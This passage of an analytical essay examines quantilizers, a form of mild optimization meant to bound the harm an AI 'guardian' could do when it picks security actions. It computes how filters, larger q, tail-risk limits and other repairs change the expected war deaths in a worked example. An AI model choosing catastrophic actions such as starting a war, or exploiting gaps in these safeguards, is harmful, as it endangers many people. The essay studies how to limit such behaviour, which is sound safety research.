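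The number of states is a serious obstacle, however. A world described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states, and international politics involves far more than 30 facts. The method also assumes that the designers know how every action changes the world. Kosoy listed cases where the agent has to learn these effects or can't fully observe the current state as future work.

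The assumption about costs is weaker than Taylor's additive one, but the guarantee now depends on how the designers define a state. In the trading example, the state would have to include the contents of the other computer's file. If the designers left the file out, because they didn't know about it or because a million bits have 2^1,000,000 possible values, the agent's trades would all seem to lead to ordinary states. A guardian's designers would have to include whatever turns a series of ordinary moves into a war, such as how a rival government interprets them.

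The designers would also need to know how often the officials would reach the dangerous states, which are the rarest. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days. If the designers counted it as the only time since 1945 that officials had been on the brink of nuclear war, b(s) for that state would be about 0.04%. Counting a second crisis of the same length would double both b(s) and the time the guardian could spend on the brink for the same penalty.

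## Changes that tighten the bound, and what each one costs

Designers who find C/q too high can lower C, raise q or add a different kind of limit. We can test these changes on the thousand-action example, where the bound at q = 0.01 is 100,099 deaths and the single war accounts for all but 99 of them. Quantilizing whole policies doesn't help here, because starting the war takes only one decision.

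### Removing wars from the record

The most obvious fix is to remove wars, purges and mass surveillance from the base distribution before the agent picks an action. MIRI cautions that a quantilizer's quality depends strongly on how its designers specify that distribution, which is why filtering it can help. Without the war, the other 999 actions kill 990 people in total, so C falls from about 1,001 deaths to about 1. The bound at q = 0.01 falls to 99 deaths, though the true worst case is ten because no remaining action kills more than that.

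Real filters miss things, and a few missed wars undo much of the gain.

| Share of wars the filter misses | C | Bound at q = 0.01 | Highest chance of war per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 199 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 11 | 1,100 | 0.1% |
| 3% | 31 | 3,100 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 101 | 10,100 | 1% |
| 100% | 1,001 | 100,099 | 10% |

A filter that misses 1% of wars brings the agent's chance of starting a war back down to 0.1%, the same as the officials'. In general, a quantilizer is no more likely than the officials to start a war if the filter's miss rate is at most q.

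Designers would need data on many wars to show that a filter is that good. By the 3/N rule, it would have to catch every one of about 300 wars before they could rule out a miss rate above 1%. Clauset's list has 95 interstate wars, so catching all of them would still leave a miss rate of 3% possible. Adding the 191 civil wars since 1946 brings the total close to 300, but historians already recognize all of these conflicts as wars, which makes them an easy test.

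Harmful actions with innocent labels, like the NKVD's purges, are harder to catch. Other actions lead to disaster only through bad luck. Suppose each of the 99 actions that kill ten people also has a one in 10,000 chance of escalating into a war that kills a million. Each then has an expected cost of 110 deaths, and deleting the planned war leaves C at about 11 and the bound at about 1,090. Designers could remove the risk of escalation only by deleting all 99 actions.

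The filter also has to cover the right harms. Under the earlier surveillance weights, deleting only wars cuts C from 1,065 to 65 if a year under surveillance is as bad as losing a day of life. If it is as bad as losing two months, C falls only from 3,114 to 2,114. Wars are fairly easy to recognize, but surveillance has no clear boundary with passport checks and tax records, so somebody would have to decide what counts.

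How many lives a filter loses depends on the threat. In the earlier example with one drastic action and 20 careful operations, deleting the drastic action lowers the average number of lives saved at q = 0.02 only from 405 to 400. The loss can be much larger with the armed group that border controls would half contain and that could be stopped by a war that kills 3,000 people. If the group would otherwise kill 50,000 people, the war saves 47,000 on balance and border controls save 25,000, so a guardian that can't go to war saves 22,000 fewer. A rival who knows about the filter also has less reason to back down.

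Governments could keep decisions about war for themselves, and most would probably insist on it. This would make the guardian's bound much lower, but the bound would cover only the guardian's share of the harm, and officials would still start wars at their usual rate.

### Picking from a larger share

Raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the bound in the thousand-action example from 100,099 deaths to 10,010. It also cuts the highest possible chance of war from 10% to 1%, so designers who accept at most a 1% chance per decision need a q of at least 0.1.

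The usefulness lost to this change depends on how rare the good actions are. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score of the selected actions falls from 2.67 to 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, a loss of about a third. In the example with 20 careful operations among 1,000 actions, the average number of lives saved falls from 410 to 89, because 79 of the top 100 actions are routine measures. Quantilizing works best when actions that are much better than average are also fairly common.

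The limited experimental evidence supports this. In Hopper, Carey found that the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but those with q = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 did not improve on imitation substantially. This is discouraging for a guardian, because people would want one mainly for threats that officials handle badly, where good actions are likely to be rare.

Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, measures how hard a quantilizer optimizes by −log(q). In base 2, this is 6.6 for q = 0.01 and 3.3 for q = 0.1, so the safer q = 0.1 gives up half of the optimization. He suggests thinking of a quantilizer with q = 0.001 as roughly as capable as the best of 1,000 humans, though he warns readers not to trust this intuition. By the same rough comparison, a guardian with q = 0.1 would be about as good as the best of ten officials, which may not be enough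 to justify building one.

Designers who start with a large q will be tempted to lower it. A reader of Gillen's post pointed out that a little more optimization always looks attractive, because each step does little extra damage and people may notice only afterwards that they have gone too far. If disasters are rare, designers would get little warning. Suppose the war ranks first and designers simulate 20 decisions at q = 0.1 and another 20 at q = 0.05. The chance of seeing no war would be 82% in the first set and 67% in the second.

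Gillen hopes to reduce this temptation by deriving q from evidence about how reliable the stated utility is, instead of choosing it by hand. The evidence would be a *generalization bound*, a proven upper limit on a program's average error on new cases like those it learned from. These limits can be very loose. In his example, a program that recognizes handwritten digits has a proven error limit of about 16%, but its actual error rate is about 1.8%. Testing on held-back data gives a tighter limit if new cases resemble the old ones, but for a threat score, that data would contain few wars or none.

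### Limiting disasters directly

The cost bound limits an average, and researchers in other areas of AI have criticized limits of this kind. *Safe reinforcement learning* trains agents by trial and error under a safety limit, usually on expected cost. According to *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, such limits do not keep agents safe with high probability. The paper's method instead constrains a quantile, for example by requiring that the cost exceed some level at most 1% of the time, and uses sampling to estimate how each change to the agent would move that quantile. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, likewise argue that training a language model to limit average harm protects poorly against rare, catastrophic behaviour.

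A guardian's designers could add a limit of this kind to the probability cap. Suppose they limit the chance of war to 0.1%, the same as the officials', and keep q = 0.01. If the war ranks first, the agent chooses it with probability 0.1% and divides the remaining probability among the next-best actions. Its expected toll is at most about 1,010 deaths, compared with 100,009 under the cap alone, and it loses hardly any score.

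Limiting the worst-fraction average is stricter because it accounts for how deadly the war is. If the worst 1% of the guardian's outcomes may average no more than 1,000 deaths, the guardian can start the war at most about once in 100,000 decisions, and its expected toll is about 20 deaths. The officials would fail this test, since their own worst 1% average 100,009 deaths. Unlike a limit on the chance of war, this limit also requires an estimate of the average size of a very large war, which can change by a factor of ten depending on the choice of ceiling and curve.

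Both limits need a model that predicts the cost of each action, and quantilizers were attractive because they don't need one. If the model predicts that the war will kill only ten people, the limit never takes effect, and the agent can start the war 10% of the time. The probability cap still protects against actions whose costs the model underestimates, so it makes sense to combine the cap with a limit. If the model misses 1% of wars, those wars add about 1,000 deaths to the bound, as they do with the imperfect filter.

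A limit leaves war available at a low rate, whereas a filter removes it. The limit has an odd result when only a war could stop a threat, because the guardian would start the war one time in 1,000 and let the threat go ahead the other 999 times.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) offers a way to enforce such limits when the harm score is crude. Machine-generated scores often have no natural scale, so it is unclear how much harm a score of 0.7 represents. The method uses examples with known harm to find, for each tolerable level of risk, the score at which to start rejecting a model's answers. It comes with a proof for a family of risk measures and works without retraining the model. But new cases have to resemble the examples, although the paper suggests that reweighting the examples might correct for a change in conditions.

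A guardian would face very different conditions from those in its examples, which would all come from a world without a guardian. Designers would also need about 300,000 recorded actions without a war to confirm a rate of at most one war in 100,000 actions.

### Cutting off the top of the ranking

A quantilizer can still pick the highest-scoring action, the one a maximizer would take. *Mild optimization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists a May 2023 question in which Alex Altair asked why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. The agent could pick from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the action at the 99th percentile with no randomness.

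The usual objection to cutting off the top is that it doesn't improve the guarantee. In the thousand-action example, suppose the designers exclude the highest-ranked action and let the agent pick from ranks 2 to 10. If the war ranks first, the agent never starts it and kills at most ten people. If the war ranks second, its probability rises from 10% to 11% because the agent picks from nine actions instead of ten, and the bound rises to about 111,200 deaths. Picking from ranks 2 to 11 restores the old bound but lowers the average score. Always taking the action at the 99th percentile is far worse, because the agent is certain to start the war if it ranks there.

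All this assumes that the designers know only the average cost, so the war could be anywhere in the ranking. If they know that disasters are concentrated at the very top, they should come to a different conclusion. In the example with the drastic action that scores 500, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 saves 405 lives on average, but if that action is a war that kills a million people, the quantilizer also causes 50,000 expected deaths. If the designers cut off the top 0.1% and let the agent pick from the next 2%, it saves 400 lives and kills nobody.

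But suppose the officials had predicted that the war would save 399 lives, not 500. It would then rank 21st, just below the careful operations. The ordinary quantilizer would pick from ranks 1 to 20 and never start the war. A quantilizer that excludes the top-ranked option would pick from ranks 2 to 21 and start the war 5% of the time.

One reply in the forum discussion accepted excluding the highest-scoring actions for a task like stacking blocks, where disasters would probably come from strange plans with extreme scores. For a task beyond normal human achievement, the designers want the agent to do something unlikely, so they can't also restrict it to likely actions. Preventing catastrophes that human officials have failed to prevent looks more like the second kind of task.

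Gillen works out when cutting off the top is best. In his setting, the agent has a probability distribution for the true utility of each policy, rather than a single score. He measures the distribution's error on a policy by −log of the density it gives to the true value, so the error is high when that density is low. The designers know a limit B on the average error over the base distribution.

He then considers every way of reweighting the base distribution and defines a more general q:

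q = (average weight) / (largest weight)

An ordinary quantilizer gives weight 1 to the top share and 0 to everything else, so this formula gives the usual q. The usual proof still works for any reweighting, so the expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost. Gillen applies this bound to the error itself, after adding a constant d so that the error can't be negative. The agent's average error is then at most (B + d)/q − d. His agent considers every true utility function compatible with that limit and chooses the reweighting with the best worst-case result.

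The best reweighting is often an ordinary quantilizer, but it leaves out the highest-ranked policies when their estimates are too noisy. A policy with a noisy estimate could have a very low true value without surprising the agent much, so an adversary can do a lot of damage there while staying within the limit. In Taylor's version, where the designers know only the average size of the errors, leaving out the highest-ranked policies is never optimal.

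Gillen's agent therefore benefits from knowing which of its estimates to distrust. His demonstrations are toy examples in which he constructed the distribution and made up a limit more than ten times the actual error. A guardian would need to know that its predictions for drastic measures are especially unreliable. That is plausible, since such measures have few precedents, but the lack of precedents also makes it hard to say how unreliable the predictions are.

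In *AISC team report*, from the volunteer research programme AI Safety Camp, Fischer and colleagues (2023) assume even more knowledge. Their agent knows the exact distribution of the errors, so it can calculate each action's expected true value from its score and take the best one without randomizing. In one example, true values follow a bell curve and the spread of the errors varies from action to action. Actions with scores fairly close to the average then have the highest expected value, and those with extremely high scores are expected to be no better than average. In another example, the error distribution has several separate peaks. The expected value rises and falls repeatedly as the score goes up, so excluding only the highest scores would leave bad regions in the middle.

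Fischer and colleagues found that the problem returns if the agent's beliefs about the errors are wrong, because the agent then maximizes a mistaken estimate of the true value. This is Goodhart's law one level up, and adding beliefs about the quality of those beliefs only moves the problem up another level. They say they remain confused about what a correct starting belief would contain, and mention rules such as "don't kill people" as an extreme example of the knowledge it should include. For security actions, a rule like that acts as a filter.

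### Guarding only against costs a program can learn

The cost bound covers every possible cost function, and a commenter on Taylor's 2015 post objected that this makes quantilizers hard to build. When q is very small, sampling until an action lands in the top q fraction takes too long, and designers can't train an agent to respect every possible cost because they can't compute that objective.

The comment proposed guarding only against cost functions that a computer can calculate efficiently and learn. Designers would train two programs in parallel, one to search for a cost function that makes the agent look much worse than the officials, and the other to adjust the agent to do better on that function. This resembles existing methods of *apprenticeship learning*, in which a program learns a task from an expert's behaviour.

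A reply suggested a betting game that doesn't need a cost function. A second program sees an action and can bet that the agent, rather than an official, took it. For q = 0.01, the designers could have the program win one point if it is right and lose 100 if it is wrong. Betting on an action then has a positive expected score only if the agent takes that action more than 100 times as often as the officials do. If no bet has a positive expected score, the agent obeys the probability cap.

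These proposals leave C and q unchanged and reduce the range of harms that the guarantee covers. In the thousand-action example, suppose the learned cost functions depend on whether an action kills anybody, but not on how many people it kills. They then assign the war the same cost as the 99 actions that kill ten people. Officials take an action from this group 10% of the time, so the group's cap at q = 0.01 is 1,000%, which is no restriction. The agent could start the war every time and kill a million people, ten times the original bound.

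If the program can recognize the war, the original bound of 100,099 still applies. But rare harms are the hardest to learn, and a training set of 1,000 recorded actions would include the war about once. The betting program has the same weakness, since it must recognize the war to bet on it. The proposal also lets the agent search for good plans that officials would almost never think of, as long as no learned cost function flags them. This could let through a disastrous plan that the cost functions fail to detect.

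### Adapting to the measured tail

Some recent work on language models uses the shape of the tail to set how strongly a system selects. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, start from the best-of-n method and argue that no fixed degree of selection suits every prompt. Hard selection works well when high scores are rare, but when many answers have very high scores, it tends to pick those that the reward model overrates.

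Scores run from 0 to 1. The method takes the K highest scores, r₁ to r_K, and compares their distances from a perfect score with that of the next answer down, r_(K+1):

κ = average of ln((1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − rᵢ)) over the top K answers

This is the reciprocal of the formula for the tail index of wars, applied to distances from 1. A large κ means that many answers crowd close to the maximum, and this is what Hsu and colleagues mean by a heavy tail. They then calculate

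α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is a typical value, such as the median over all prompts. An answer with score r gets a weight of (1 + (α − 1)r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)), and the method picks one answer at random in proportion to the weights. The number λ sets the overall strength of selection. When κ is small, α is close to 1 and the weights grow exponentially with the score. When κ is large, α approaches 2 and they grow only in a straight line. These extremes correspond to penalizing KL and χ².

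With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.5 when α is close to 1, 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5 (the setting for a typical prompt), and 1.8 times as likely at α = 2.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models. The questions covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, and multiple-choice mathematics and chemistry, so a program could check the answers. For each question, they drew up to 1,024 answers from a pool of 4,096. As the number of draws grew, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, even though its reward-model scores kept improving. The fixed χ² rule avoided the fall but stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached a higher peak than the χ² rule and didn't decline afterwards. The results were similar in a test on human preferences, although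 that test used another reward model as a stand-in for true quality.

Gillen's more general q can be used to calculate how this would change the cost bound. Suppose the scores of the officials' actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, λ is 0.1 and the method draws many actions. The average weight divided by the largest is then 0.1 when α is close to 1, and 0.55 when α is 2. In the thousand-action example, the bound is about 10,010 deaths for the harder selection (α close to 1) and 1,835 for the gentler one (α of 2).

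But the method would choose between these two based on the tail of the scores, which may not resemble the tail of the harm. If few scores were close to the maximum, the method would select harder and the bound would be more than five times as high, regardless of the officials' record of war.

Designers could apply the same estimator to harm, but they would need data from the tail. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimator can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and Clauset had only 51 wars in his tail after nearly two centuries. If an agent drew 1,024 actions from the thousand-action example, the sample would have a 36% chance of containing no war, and so showing no tail. At the earlier rate of one war in 2,200 actions, the chance would be 63%.

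Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Expectations*, also work with language models, which can occasionally produce a harmful conversation or insecure code. Their method, *quantile-guided alignment*, lets users specify how much to improve any quantile, such as the quality level that the worst 5% of answers fall below, for several qualities at once. It enforces these targets by adding terms to the training reward. In experiments on conversation and code, it significantly improved the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance.

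A quantile target, like value-at-risk, limits how often harm exceeds a threshold but not how large that harm can be. If designers require that a guardian cause more than ten deaths at most 1% of the time, it can still start the war in 1% of its decisions. Its expected toll is then up to about 10,010 deaths, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The designers could set the target at 0.01%, but checking it would take about 30,000 actions without a war.

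Tail data are much easier to get for language models than for security interventions. A company can generate thousands of answers in an afternoon, examine the worst ones and try again, because a bad answer in a test harms nobody. Security officials' decisions lead to only a few wars per decade, and starting more to collect data would be unacceptable.

### The repairs side by side

Some of the changes work better together. A filter that misses 1% of wars lowers C to about 11, and raising q to 0.1 then gives a bound of 110 deaths and a chance of war of at most 0.01% per decision. The combination also has both drawbacks, since the guardian can't go to war against a threat that nothing else would stop, and it does little better than a good official against other threats.

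The table gives the bound on expected deaths in the thousand-action example, with q = 0.01 unless it shows another value.

| Repair | What it changes | New bound | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100,099 | One war makes up nearly all of it |
| Remove wars perfectly | C | 99 | Disguised harms, and threats that only war would stop |
| Remove 99% of wars | C | 1,100 | Too few known wars to prove the miss rate |
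| Raise q to 0.1 | 1/q | 10,010 | Loses rare good actions |
| Limit the chance of war to 0.1% | Probability of recognized disasters | 1,010 | Needs a cost model that recognizes the war |
| Cut off the top 0.1% | Which actions the agent can pick, and 1/q | 111,200 | Harmful actions may rank lower |
| Guard only against learnable costs | Which harms the bound covers | Up to 1,000,000 | Rare harms are the hardest to learn |
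| Adapt selection to the tail of the scores | 1/q | 1,835 to 10,010 | Ignores the tail of the harm |
| Set a target for the worst 1% of outcomes | Probability of harm above a set level | 10,010 | Ignores how bad the worst outcomes are |
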